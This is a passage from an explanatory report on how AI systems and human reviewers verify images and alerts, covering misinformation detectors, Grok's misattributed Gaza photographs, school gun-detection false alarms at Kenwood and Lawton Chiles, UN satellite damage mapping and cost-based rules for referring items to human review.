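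Two detectors trained on NewsCLIPpings had similar trouble with posts from social media. SEN and Sniffer score 87.1% and 88.4% on that dataset, but *XFacta* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that they scored only 52.6% and 56.1% on posts from X, half of which were fake. The comparison is a little unfair because some of the fake posts had AI-generated images or false statements, which the detectors were not trained to detect. But SEN also labeled 42% of the real posts fake, and Sniffer 29%. *Out-of-Context Misinformation Detection via Variational Domain-Invariant Learning with Test-Time Training* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that detectors tend to do poorly on kinds of news that were not in their training data.

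### What general models with search add

A general multimodal model can decide what to look up, read the pages it finds and cite the one that confirms or refutes the caption. Its accuracy depends heavily on the evidence its search finds, as Xiao and colleagues showed by giving GPT-4o different evidence about the same 240 posts.

| Evidence | Real posts called real | Fake posts called fake | Misused photographs called fake |
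|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 90.8% | 93.8% |
| Text from a search for the caption | 97.5% | 76.7% | 77.1% |
| Text from a reverse image search | 70.0% | 85.8% | 83.3% |
| Text from searches based on the model's own questions | 80.0% | 75.0% | 60.4% |

Without evidence, GPT-4o called about half of the real posts fake, so its high scores on fake posts partly reflect a tendency to call posts fake. Searching for the caption confirmed nearly all the real posts, but it made the model worse at recognising misused photographs. If a caption describes a real event and the picture comes from another one, the search confirms the event but provides no information about the picture. The questions the model generated often didn't address the false detail. With the evidence from those questions, it was right about only 60% of misused photographs, while its average stated confidence was 89%.

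The best version combined the caption search with the reverse image search and left out untrustworthy websites. It scored 88.8% on 2,160 further posts, much better than the specialised detectors. But all the real posts came from CNN, Fox News, The Guardian and the BBC, and other outlets usually cover the same events. A true post from the only witness to an event would be much harder to confirm.

*EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on 1,527 images without captions. A model has to decide whether the situation in each image has factual support, regardless of how the image was made. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on supported images and its accuracy on unsupported images.

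| Model | Balanced accuracy, image only | Balanced accuracy with search | Answers with sufficient evidence, image only | Answers with sufficient evidence, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 78.1% | 3.7% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.6% | 81.6% | 9.1% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.6% | 62.4% | 5.6% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 68.7% | 71.7% | 6.7% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.7% | 72.3% | 1.7% | 42.9% |

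Search and image-inspection tools improved the models' accuracy only modestly and made no real difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro's. *WorldFact-Bench* (2026) also found uneven gains from search alone. The models' evidence improved much more than their accuracy, which matters because a person can check an answer that cites its sources.

Search can also make a model wrongly reject more images. The smallest Qwen model wrongly rejected 21% of the supported images when it received only the image, and 49% when it could search. Wang and colleagues then trained it on examples of good investigations, which reduced the error rate on supported images to 20% and raised its balanced accuracy to 79.1%. Much of the problem was therefore in how the model used its search results.

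### When the web has no record yet

Suppose that in the hours after an attack, people post 1,000 photographs that they say show it. Of these, 900 are new and genuine, and 100 are old pictures of other events. A reverse image search finds copies of 80 of the old pictures from before the attack, which proves that their captions are false. Only 20 of the other 920 posts, or about 2%, are false, so a system that rejected every picture without outside support would remove 900 genuine photographs to catch those 20.

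If 100 AI-generated images are added, they will have no earlier copies either, so 120 of the 1,020 unmatched posts (12%) will be false, and the search can't separate them from the true ones. Finding no earlier copy is some evidence that a picture is new, but a new picture may be AI-generated.

*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that tested whether systems can recognise when evidence is insufficient. Six teams received 352 real claims with images, taken from fact-checking articles. A correct verdict counted only if the system also supplied good enough evidence, and the best team scored 54.6%. Always answering "refuted" would have been right for 78% of the claims, so the evidence requirement explains much of the low score. The program that scored the evidence agreed only weakly with human judges.

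For about 21 claims, the right answer was that there was not enough evidence. The winning system got credit for none of them and the runner-up for about one. These figures are unreliable because there were so few cases, but Cao and colleagues also argue that insufficient or conflicting evidence is inherently difficult for models.

Most teams did better on the newest claims. The winner scored 73% on the 22 claims published after January 2025 and 53% on the older ones, perhaps because evidence about recent events is easier to find. This is only weak evidence that the systems would do well on breaking news, because the sample is small and fact-checkers had already investigated every claim. Reverse image search may also miss a picture that has appeared online before, though using several search engines helps. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026), which describes the third-placed system, reports that the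 search sometimes returned nothing.

### Grok and the photographs from Gaza

In August 2025, users of X asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, where a photograph of an emaciated girl came from. Grok answered that it showed Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen, in October 2018. According to *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025), the girl was actually nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas, and a photographer for the news agency AFP had taken the picture in Gaza City on 2 August 2025. People used Grok's answer to accuse Aymeric Caron, a French politician who had posted the photograph, of spreading disinformation.

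Grok eventually acknowledged the mistake but repeated it the next day. Louis de Diesbach, a technology ethics researcher, told AFP that explaining an error to a chatbot doesn't change its training. Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, also placed the photograph in Yemen, even though AFP's articles were part of its training data.

It is unclear whether Grok searched the web before answering. A model trained before August 2025 could not have learned about this photograph, so without a successful search it may have relied on older pictures of famine. A malnourished child in Gaza can look much like one in Yemen, and TRT World made the opposite mistake later that month.

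For other photographs, the correct date and place were already online. Grok also wrongly said that one Associated Press photograph from July 2025 was taken in Iraq in 2014, and that another was taken in Yemen in 2016. DW's *Fact check* (2025) traced the first to the agency with an ordinary reverse image search, and the agency's records showed when and where both were taken. By then, users had filled the replies to a post by US Senator Bernie Sanders with Grok's claim that the second was from Yemen.

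Many pages can repeat the same mistake, which could mislead the next system that searches for the picture. The reviewers at Minab had the same problem because they shared a source. Abdelnabi and colleagues saw no contradictory evidence in their data and didn't test for it. In the XFacta tests, leaving out untrustworthy websites improved GPT-4o's accuracy by only one or two percentage points, and nobody had planted false pages to fool the model.

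### The altered satellite image of an American base

Early in the 2026 war with Iran, the *Tehran Times*, a newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, posted a pair of satellite images on X that it said showed an American base in Qatar before and after an attack destroyed radar equipment there. Chopra (2026) reports in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* that researchers recognised the "after" image as an AI-altered version of a 2025 Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain. A row of cars stood in the same positions in the Google Earth image and the altered one. The altered image received millions of views.

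The older image showed that someone had altered the picture and that the caption named the wrong country. A fake-image detector might have caught the alteration, but it could not have identified the base. A damage classifier could have made matters worse by correctly labelling the equipment in the picture as destroyed.

This check works only if someone can find the original, and a wholly invented scene has none. A recent picture of the same place can help instead. The satellite company Vantor used its own images to help confirm that pictures that seemed to show the passenger terminal at Niamey airport in Niger on fire were fake. Some generated images also carry an invisible watermark. AFP found SynthID, a watermark for images made with Google's AI, in a fake satellite picture of a supposed strike on a painted outline of an aircraft in Iran. Finding no SynthID watermark would have proved little,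 because someone could have made the picture with another company's tool.

### The Haifa video and provenance records

On 15 June 2025, two days into that year's war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings with text describing it as live from Haifa. The video received more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but Meta's automated systems did not prioritize it for human review. On the day it was posted, a misinformation classifier also queued it for outside fact-checkers, who never reviewed it. Unlike the classifier that removed a video in the Al-Shifa case without human review, this one referred the post to people, but according to the Oversight Board, Meta flags far more posts than fact-checkers can review.

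AFP had already identified a very similar TikTok video as AI-generated. Meta copies a fact-checker's rating only to identical or nearly identical posts, and the text laid over the Facebook version may have prevented a match. Copying ratings to less similar posts would have caught more versions, but it could also have labelled genuine footage that looks similar.

The Oversight Board ruled that Meta should have added its "High Risk AI" label, which warns that AI-generated material could deceive people about an important matter. It did not call for removal under the misinformation rules, because the video was unlikely to cause imminent violence. Only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply this label. They did not examine the video until the Board chose the case, and then decided it was too late for a label to be useful. The Board's questions also led Meta to investigate the page. Meta disabled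 three accounts for breaking its rules, including those on false identity and artificially increasing engagement, which also removed the page and the video. The page's behaviour therefore provided useful evidence that was not in the video.

The decision also recommends wider use of provenance records, which are data stored with a file about how it was made and edited. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Meta, publishes a standard for them. Meta automatically labelled still images whose data identified them as AI-generated, but for video it relied on users to disclose AI use, which someone trying to deceive people is unlikely to do. The Oversight Board urged Meta to attach records and invisible watermarks to everything its own AI tools produce, after reports that it did so inconsistently, and to show the records to users.

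Some AI tools attach no record, and users can easily strip one out before posting. A missing record is weak evidence of a fake, because a witness's genuine video may lack one too. Treating it as proof would help people who dismiss real footage as fabricated, as the Board saw during protests in Iran and the American operation to capture Venezuela's president. An image with a complete record can still have a false caption. Even if the Yemeni photograph had carried its original date and place, someone would have had to compare them with the story to catch TRT World's mistake.

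## Gun detection in schools: two ways human review failed

Several companies sell software that searches images from a school's existing security cameras for visible guns. People may have only seconds to check one of its alerts, whereas they can often check a caption over hours or days. None of these systems is completely accurate, so a person has to verify every alert, according to the Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025). Between October and December 2025, people checked false alarms at two American schools, and armed police still came looking for a gunman. At Kenwood High School in Maryland, reviewers correctly cancelled the alert, but the principal didn't see the cancellation. At Lawton Chiles Middle School in Florida, reviewers confirmed the alert.

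### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice. Omnilert's software flagged an image of Allen as possibly showing a gun. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times.

| Time | Event |
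|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police department representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's assigned police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

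Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal was meant to receive it only for information, because the central safety office decides whether to call the police. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated why the police were called, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings. The principal opened the alert in a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the later text cancelling the alert. The principal also tried to contact safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after the police said they had cleared the school grounds.

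The first officer arrived 17 minutes after the reviewers had cancelled the alert. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, the four students say that eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched all four. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises the complaint.

Omnilert had reported a possible gun for people to check, but that uncertainty was lost along the way, and the officers responded to a report of a person with a weapon. The police department also already had the right answer, because its own representative had helped to cancel the alert. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes several officers studying the image after the search and deciding that it looked more like a bag. They might have decided the same if they had studied it on the way, but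 after the search they knew there was no gun, which made the bag easier to recognise.

### What the Inspector General found

The Inspector General's report, published in November 2025, says that the software responded to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held something that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers, and did not simply mistake a crisp packet for a gun. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), the object's reflective surface also contributed. People often hold their hands this way when holding guns, but also when holding other things, so the cue can act as a shortcut.

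Omnilert's monitoring staff had dismissed 96% of the objects the software flagged in the district. Fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded to the school system between November 2023 and November 2025 required anyone to notify the police. So out of every 1,000 flagged objects, about 40 reached the district and fewer than one required notifying the police.

In their lawsuit, the students treat these figures as a false positive rate above 99%, but Matthews points out that some of the alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Omnilert's *Experts share the value of AI security technology* lists police officers, military cadets and props for school plays among the alerts that its reviewers dismissed. When the software flags a police officer's pistol, it may have correctly identified the object as a gun. The alert is unnecessary because an officer is carrying the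 gun, which a reviewer can usually tell from the uniform. How often police were needed therefore doesn't show how often the software misidentified an object.

Omnilert also quotes the Inspector General, Richard Henry, as telling a radio station that the system "works 100% of the time". Henry probably meant that the software did its job of sending possible threats to people, not that every flag was correct, since the same page reports that reviewers dismissed about 96% of them. But the figures count only what the software flagged, so they don't include any guns it missed.

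The Inspector General found no racial bias in the software because, according to the Banner, it considers a moving object and not race or gender. This reason is weak, since a program that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes with dark skin in poor light. Comparing false alarms among students with different skin tones would be a better test. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, rejects the finding and has also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which testing the software could not answer.

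The recommendations mostly concern communication. The Inspector General advised the district to review how many people receive alerts, to use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format, and to train senior staff and police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations.

The number of recipients involves a real trade-off. Maryland school systems send alerts to several people so that a gun won't go unnoticed if one of them is busy. But each recipient can also revive an alert that someone else has cancelled. If a dozen people each have a 1% chance of acting on a cancelled alert without noticing the cancellation, the chance that at least one does so is

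$$1 - 0.99^{12} \approx 11\%.$$

An app could reduce this risk by displaying "cancelled" across the image, so that anyone who enlarged the supposed gun would see the word. The precinct could also check with the safety office before sending officers or while they are on their way.

### The clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School

On 9 December 2025, police received an alert about a man in camouflage inside Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, holding a suspected weapon "in the position of a shouldered rifle". The school went into lockdown, and an officer searched classrooms without finding anyone. Dispatchers then told the officer that the weapon might be a band instrument. In the band room, the officer found a student with a clarinet, dressed as a military character from the Christmas film *Red One* for a themed dress-up day. These details come from The Washington Post's *A school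 locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025).

The alert came from ZeroEyes, a company whose trained employees review what its software flags before they notify schools and police. The reviewers apparently judged the same image as the software, without knowing about the dress-up day. According to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026), ZeroEyes keeps its reviewers' screens blank until the software identifies a possible gun, and never shows them a live feed. This limits how much they watch students, but they also can't follow a suspect for a few more seconds or see whether other students are in costume.

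Knowing that it was a dress-up day could have changed how suspicious the student looked. He was also wearing a tactical vest, according to WKMG's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025). Suppose that one attacker in five dresses like this, compared with one student in 10,000 on an ordinary day. Seeing the outfit then multiplies the odds that the person is an attacker by 2,000. If one student in 50 wears something similar on a dress-up day, the outfit multiplies the odds by only 10, which makes it 200 times weaker as evidence.

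Missing context may not be the whole explanation, though. The Post reports that dispatchers learned from a closer review of the flagged image that the object might be an instrument. If that is right, the reviewers could have recognised the clarinet without knowing about the costume. WKMG instead attributes the discovery to a further look at the school's cameras and, if so, the reviewers may have needed more footage.

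Telling reviewers about a dress-up day would not have helped at Kenwood, where they had already made the right decision, and better messaging would not have corrected the wrong decision at Lawton Chiles. A school could send its reviewers a calendar of plays, cadet drills and costume days in advance, which would take no time during an alert. An attacker could choose one of those days, so reviewers should treat a listed event as a reason to look again, not as a reason to rule out a threat.

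Local reviewers are also more likely to know about such events. The three people who cancelled the Kenwood alert worked for the school system or the local police, and did so in about two minutes. ZeroEyes' reviewers work in a remote operations centre. Undark reports that this type of system is said to take less than five seconds from capturing an image to dispatching officers, which leaves no time to call the school.

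### Automation bias and the pull towards confirming

Automation bias, or trusting a machine's answer too readily, may have affected the US staff who reportedly relied on targeting software before the Minab strike. A gun alert could encourage it in another way, because reviewers know what they are supposed to see before they look. An ambiguous shape is easier to take for a rifle once software has labeled it one, especially when reviewers have no time to think of alternatives. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told the Post that a reviewer who hears that seconds may be critical will "err on the side of saying it's a weapon".

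This is plausible, but the two incidents don't prove it. Omnilert's staff dismissed 96% of flags, so they don't accept whatever the software gives them. But many of those flags may have been easy to reject because they showed someone in uniform, and automation bias would matter more for ambiguous images. The staff forwarded more than 100 alerts for each one that needed the police, which could reflect automation bias or instructions to pass on anything doubtful.

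A controlled experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would show reviewers ambiguous images, attach a gun alert to a random half of them, and keep the instructions and time limit the same. If reviewers called a clarinet a gun 10% of the time without the alert and 30% of the time with it, the alert would account for the extra 20 percentage points. Some increase would be reasonable, because an alert from a useful detector is evidence. The increase would show bias only if reviewers trusted the alert more than the detector's record justified. Repeating the test with a longer time limit would show how much of the error came from haste.

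Automation bias might also have affected the principal at Kenwood, who reported the alert after watching the video and enlarging the image. Three other people had reviewed the same alert and found no threat. But the principal had tried to reach safety staff and may have felt unable to rule out a gun, so calling the police could have been ordinary caution.

The principal had also probably seen far fewer alerts than the central office. The Banner reports only that the system had sent "thousands". If the district received 3,000 over two years, its central staff handled about four a day, while each of the county's 165 schools averaged about nine a year. People who see alerts every day have more chance to learn how rarely one is serious.

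Frequent false alarms can also make reviewers more likely to dismiss a real gun. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network warned in the Post about "alarm fatigue", in which people stop taking alerts seriously. A school therefore can't judge its reviewers only by how many false alarms they stop.

### Whether a false alarm costs less than a missed gun

ZeroEyes does not think it made a mistake at Lawton Chiles. Its co-founder Sam Alaimo told the Post that it was better to send police than not to, and that school and police officials want an alert if there is even "a fraction of a doubt". Omnilert likewise says its system worked as designed at Kenwood by detecting a possible threat and sending it to people for review.

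The argument about costs can be written as an inequality. Let $p$ be the probability that an alert concerns an armed attacker, $q$ the chance that sending police because of it prevents the harm, $L$ the harm that an attack would do and $F$ the average harm of an armed response to a false alarm. On these terms alone, sending police is worthwhile if

$$pqL > (1-p)F, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{F}{qL}.$$

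Suppose an attack does 10,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. If police always prevented the attack, it would be worth sending them even when the chance of an attacker was only about 1 in 10,000. If they prevented it one time in 50, the chance would have to be at least about 1 in 200. Alaimo's position can therefore be sound even if nearly every alert is false, but only if the alerts prevent harm often enough.

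The shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 illustrates why $q$ could be low. A 17-year-old fired ten shots in 17 seconds, killing one student and wounding another before shooting himself. The school was running Omnilert, but the gun was not visible to the cameras that used the software. Even an immediate alert could hardly have brought police from outside within 17 seconds. At Kenwood, the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's report. An alert would help more if an attacker displayed the gun well before firing, or if the school could lock its doors within seconds.

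False alarms can harm students as well as waste time. Allen has had therapy and avoids the benches where police arrested him, according to the Banner. In the lawsuit, the students recall an officer thanking them for not running away because "that would have been a real problem". If one armed response in 5,000 ended with police killing a student, a system that caused 5,000 such responses would have to save at least one life to offset that death.

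Officers can also set out while someone keeps checking the alert, provided that the dispatcher tells them it is unconfirmed and passes on any correction. At Lawton Chiles, the message about the instrument reached the officer during the search. At Kenwood, the alert was cancelled before the call, but nobody told the responding officers in time.

Few of the figures needed to test the defence are public. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that ZeroEyes has released little data on its accuracy, false positives or verified interventions. In Baltimore County, a school board member asked in 2024 what the cameras had found. WYPR (2024) reported that Superintendent Myriam Rogers described the system mainly as a deterrent, said its effect on people's choices could not be quantified, and offered a report on false alarms.

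| What the comparison requires | Omnilert in Baltimore County | ZeroEyes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of forwarded alerts that needed police | Fewer than 1% | No known figure |
| Real guns detected | No known count | More than 1,000 guns across all customers, but the total includes fakes |
| Share of visible guns missed | No known figure | No known figure |
| Attacks prevented | No known count | The Florida district declined to say whether there had been any |
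| Harm from false alarms | Accounts from Kenwood, but no total | Accounts from Lawton Chiles, but no total |
| Price | $560,000 a year for monitoring | $250,000 for the Florida district's subscription |

The first row is not an estimate of $p$, because police might need to respond to a replica or to a student who brought a gun without planning an attack. The true value of $p$ must be lower than the share of alerts that needed police, and could be zero for those two years.

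Baltimore County officials have shared some favourable examples with a councilman, who said the system had helped to prevent bad outcomes. Without details, outsiders can't tell whether those outcomes were shootings. The Maryland Center for School Safety found that seven of the state's school systems reported better safety from various kinds of weapon detection, including metal detectors, but noted that no definitive research shows that these systems reduce incidents.

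The companies and districts could fill several of the gaps without waiting for another attack. They could publish what each forwarded alert turned out to be, how long reviewers took and whether police responded. They could also stage tests with replica guns while students are away to measure how many visible weapons the cameras miss at different distances and in different light. Including clarinets, phones and crisp packets in those tests would show how many false alarms each school must accept to find the guns.

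## Damage mapping at the United Nations: dividing work between models and analysts

Analysts at the United Nations Satellite Centre (UNOSAT) map damage from disasters and wars for humanitarian agencies. Unlike the people who check gun alerts, they have hours or days for their work. Since late 2025 they have shared some of this work with a set of models. The models label most of the buildings, while the analysts supply local examples and correct the results. Such an arrangement needs a way to decide which items a person should look at.

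### How UNOSAT assesses damage by hand

UNOSAT's analysts compare high-resolution images from before and after an event and mark the damaged buildings. According to *UNOSAT Rapid Mapping Service* (Mashfiq, 2024), they aim to give a first picture of the situation within 24 hours, a preliminary damage analysis within 72 hours and in-depth assessments within two weeks. In the year to July 2023, the service responded to 59 emergencies and issued 454 maps, reports and other products.

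UNOSAT contributed to IWG-SEM's *Building Damage Assessment Chapter* (2018), a guide from an international group of emergency mappers. It recommends four labels: destroyed, damaged, possibly damaged and no visible damage. Finer grades had proved inaccurate, especially for light damage. The guide uses "no visible damage" instead of "undamaged" because an intact roof can hide damage from overhead images.

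In Gaza, after analysts mark the visible damage, a program labels any other building "possibly damaged" if it is within 75 metres of an impact crater or 15 metres of a damaged building. UNOSAT (2025) counted 192,812 damaged structures in July 2025, about 78% of all structures in the territory, and 31,429 of these were only possibly damaged. Like the disaster classifiers, this rule relies on a building's surroundings, but the label makes that clear, and readers who want only the damage that analysts saw can exclude those buildings and use the lower total of 161,383.

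Even an imperfect map can help people decide where to look. After the Myanmar earthquakes of March 2025, UNOSAT identified 28,672 buildings and structures with visible damage. UNITAR's *United Nations Satellite Center (UNOSAT)* describes how OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, combined UNOSAT's damage map with security, transport and population data, then chose 700 sites for field teams from more than 2,000 candidates.

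### What the new tool changes

Mapping damage by hand is slow when a disaster covers a large area, so UN Global Pulse, the Secretary-General's innovation lab, built a damage assessment tool with UNOSAT and Google Research. UN Global Pulse describes the steps, as do Bromley, Jauer and Matias in an earlier article.

1. The analyst creates a project and enters the kind of disaster and other facts about it.
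2. The analyst uploads images from before and after the event and outlines the area to assess.
3. Google's Open Buildings model finds the buildings and draws their outlines.
4. A general damage model gives a preliminary assessment without any local training, and the tool selects a sample of buildings for checking.
5. If the analysts want a more accurate result, they label examples from this disaster, and the tool trains a model called SKAI on them.
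6. SKAI labels the remaining buildings, and analysts review the map and correct it before UNOSAT releases it.

Local examples help because roofs, materials and image quality differ from one disaster to another. *PulseSatellite* (2020), an older tool, worked on the same principle. It let humanitarian analysts adapt a general shelter-finding model to desert terrain, and then to a particular camp.

SKAI works best with at least 500 examples of each class, which can be hard to find. If 1% of buildings are damaged, analysts would have to label about 50,000 at random to find 500 damaged ones. The tool reduces this work by using the preliminary assessment to choose the sample. If 20% of the buildings it selects are damaged, analysts need to label only about 2,500. But they also need to label some buildings with low preliminary scores, or SKAI may learn to miss the same kinds of damage as the general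 model.

Bromley and colleagues compared the tool with manual assessments of nine disasters. On average, it let the team cover seven times the area and cut the time needed for "directional findings", which show roughly where the damage is, to a sixth, or under a day. A fully corrected map may take longer. The tool also doesn't shorten the wait for usable images, which can last several days.

SKAI's accuracy was at least 0.75 when it had a large sample with enough damaged buildings. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the buildings were damaged, because labeling every building intact could score higher where damage is rare.

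UNOSAT has since used the tool in 11 emergencies in nine countries. After Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025, the tool gave preliminary damage scores to more than 385,000 buildings across 3,776 square kilometres. The results had an $r^2$ of 0.84 to 0.94 (the maximum is 1) when compared with manual assessments. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) used the maps to estimate the amount and location of debris within days instead of weeks.

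The $r^2$ values are good evidence that the tool put the damage in roughly the right places, but much weaker evidence about individual buildings. If $r^2$ is the squared correlation between the amounts of damage in each area, as UN Global Pulse's description suggests, a model that found exactly half of the damaged buildings in every area would still score a perfect 1.

Microsoft published more informative figures for its own maps of the same hurricane. *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's platform found 86% of the damaged buildings in a validation sample from Montego Bay, and that 71% of its damage flags were right. In another area, Black River, cloud hid 65,000 of 110,000 buildings. The platform labelled them unknown, which prevents users from assuming they were undamaged.

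### The UN Development Programme's trial in Gaza

UNDP tested a similar division of work in Gaza to map destroyed buildings faster than manual analysis allowed (UNDP, *GeoAI for Damage Assessment*, 2025). Its staff chose 13 blocks at random from a satellite image taken on 12 October 2024, drew 2,239 outlines in them, and labelled each outline destroyed or undestroyed. They used 80% of the samples to adapt a general image model and kept the rest for testing.

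On the test samples, 85% of the areas that the model classified as destroyed were labeled destroyed, and it found 88% of the areas with that label. UNDP then ran the model on an image from 25 January 2025, just after a ceasefire began, and matched the results to a map of building outlines. The model classified 89,892 buildings as destroyed, while UNOSAT's analysts had counted about 87,700 as destroyed or severely damaged.

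The totals are within 3% of each other, but they could be this close even if the model made many mistakes. If the test results held for the January image, about 13,500 of the 89,892 flags would be wrong and the model would have missed about 10,400 destroyed buildings. These errors nearly cancel out, so the total is usable, but a person would need to check any particular home. Error rates for January may be higher than in the test, because the test samples came from the October image.

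### When to refer an item to a person

Chow's rule, which dates from 1970, weighs the expected cost of accepting a model's label against the cost of not accepting it. Let $s$ be the model's confidence in its label, $L$ the cost of a wrong label, $r$ the cost of a review and $e$ the chance that the reviewer gets the item wrong. The model should refer the item if

$$(1-s)L > r + eL, \qquad \text{or} \qquad 1-s > \frac{r}{L} + e.$$

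Suppose a review carries a loss of 1 unit, a wrong label carries a loss of 20, and the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time. A review then has an expected loss of $1 + 0.05 \times 20 = 2$. If the model is 97% confident, accepting its label has an expected loss of 0.6, so a review isn't worthwhile. At 70% confidence the expected loss is 6, so a person should review the item. The two options have the same expected loss at 90% confidence.

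The rule is usually stated with a single number, $c$, that combines the review cost and the reviewer's errors. In this example, $c$ is 0.10. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-label version, in which the classifier accepts a label if its probability is above $1-c$ and otherwise declines to choose.

One kind of mistake is often worse than the other. If the penalty is 50 for missing a damaged building and 5 for a false alarm, and the other numbers stay the same, the rule refers every building whose probability of damage is between about 3% and 52%. An analyst would therefore check a building with a 4% probability of damage, but the model could label a building damaged at a probability of only 60%, because the penalty for a false alarm is so small.

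### Learning to defer

These calculations assume that the reviewer is equally reliable on every item. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that a model should pass an item to a second judge when the second judge's chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than the penalty for passing the item on. Their second judge is another model, but the same mathematics applies to a person.

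The difference matters when reviewers are specialists. Suppose a model is 70% accurate on 100 buildings in deep shadow and 80% accurate on 100 warehouses. An analyst is 72% accurate on the shadowed buildings and 97% accurate on the warehouses, but has time to review only 100 buildings. Sending the analyst the shadowed buildings, where the model's confidence is lowest, would yield 2 more correct labels on average, while sending the warehouses would yield 17 more.

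Learning to defer trains a system to make such choices. Its developers collect past items for which they have both the correct label and the reviewer's answer. Training penalizes the system for each error, whether by the classifier or the reviewer, and for each referral. In the standard version, developed in work from 2018 and 2020, the classifier and the referral rule learn together, so the classifier can specialize in the items it will keep. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested a related method on photographs, with three simulated reviewers based on real people's labels. The method sent images to the more suitable reviewers and had higher accuracy and lower penalties than the baseline.

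Reviewers also have limited time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) lets the cost of a review vary with the reviewers' workload. If a backlog raises that cost from 1 to 2 in the earlier example, the model should refer only items with confidence below 85%, instead of 90%.

### Confident errors and other reasons for review

Chow's rule is only as reliable as the probability it uses. A model's confidence score reflects only the model's input, as did the high score that kept the Al-Shifa video off Instagram.

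If families had moved into only 2 of the 100 warehouses in the first section's register, the calibrated score for each of the 100 labels would be 0.98. With a penalty of 20 per error, accepting a label would carry an expected penalty of 0.4, so the rule would refer none of them and miss both homes.

Suppose a list of emergency shelters includes 3 of the 100 buildings, among them both homes. For a building on the list, the chance of error is two in three and the expected cost of accepting the label is about 13, well above the cost of a review. Checking the list takes almost no effort and identifies cases that the score could not. Other facts can also justify a review by changing the likely error rate or the cost of an error.

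| Reason for review | Why the score is not enough | What the reviewer needs besides the item |
|---|---|---|
| The label depends on purpose or cause | The content can look the same whichever label is right | The caption, thread and account history for a post; event reports and land use for a burn scar |
| The event is newer than the training data | The score may no longer match the model's accuracy | Recent reports and labelled examples from the event |
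| Another record disagrees | At least one of the two is wrong or out of date | Both records, with their sources and the dates when someone last confirmed them |
| The action is irreversible | Nobody can correct the error afterwards | Evidence from an independent source, and authority to delay the action |

Jitkrittum and colleagues found that referring items based only on a model's confidence can work badly when new data differ from the training data. Analysts should therefore check more of the model's output at the start of a new disaster, and can check less once they have measured its accuracy there.

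A building's label can conflict with its label in another image as well as with a written record. After the June 2026 earthquakes in Venezuela, Robinson and colleagues recorded which buildings received different labels in overlapping images, so that someone could review them. The conflict doesn't show which label is right. In Toamasina, Madagascar, the platform labelled many buildings damaged in February 2026 and undamaged in March. The owners may have repaired them, or the model may have been wrong on one of the dates.

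For irreversible actions, a higher error cost justifies referring more items to a reviewer, but only up to a point. In the equal-cost example, the rule never refers an item if the model is less likely than the reviewer to be wrong. A higher error cost can also justify a more thorough review. If an error costs 10,000 units, an extra inquiry that reduces the reviewer's error rate from 5% to 1% saves 400 units on average, so it is worth doing even if it costs 100.

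In *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice*, Utkar (2026) warns that places with little data may seem to be at lower risk even when conditions there are serious, and recommends flagging them for closer review. This is sensible because the hardest places to reach may also need the most help.

### Giving reviewers more than the image

A reviewer who has only the same input as the model may repeat its mistake, as ZeroEyes' staff may have done with the clarinet. UNDP used two levels of review in Lebanon in 2026. In the south, staff checked the model's output building by building, but only in images. UNDP's *Rapid damage assessment estimates over USD 1.38 Billion in building damage* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 85% from this check. Staff could use the images to spot a shadow the model had misread, but not a cracked wall under an intact roof.

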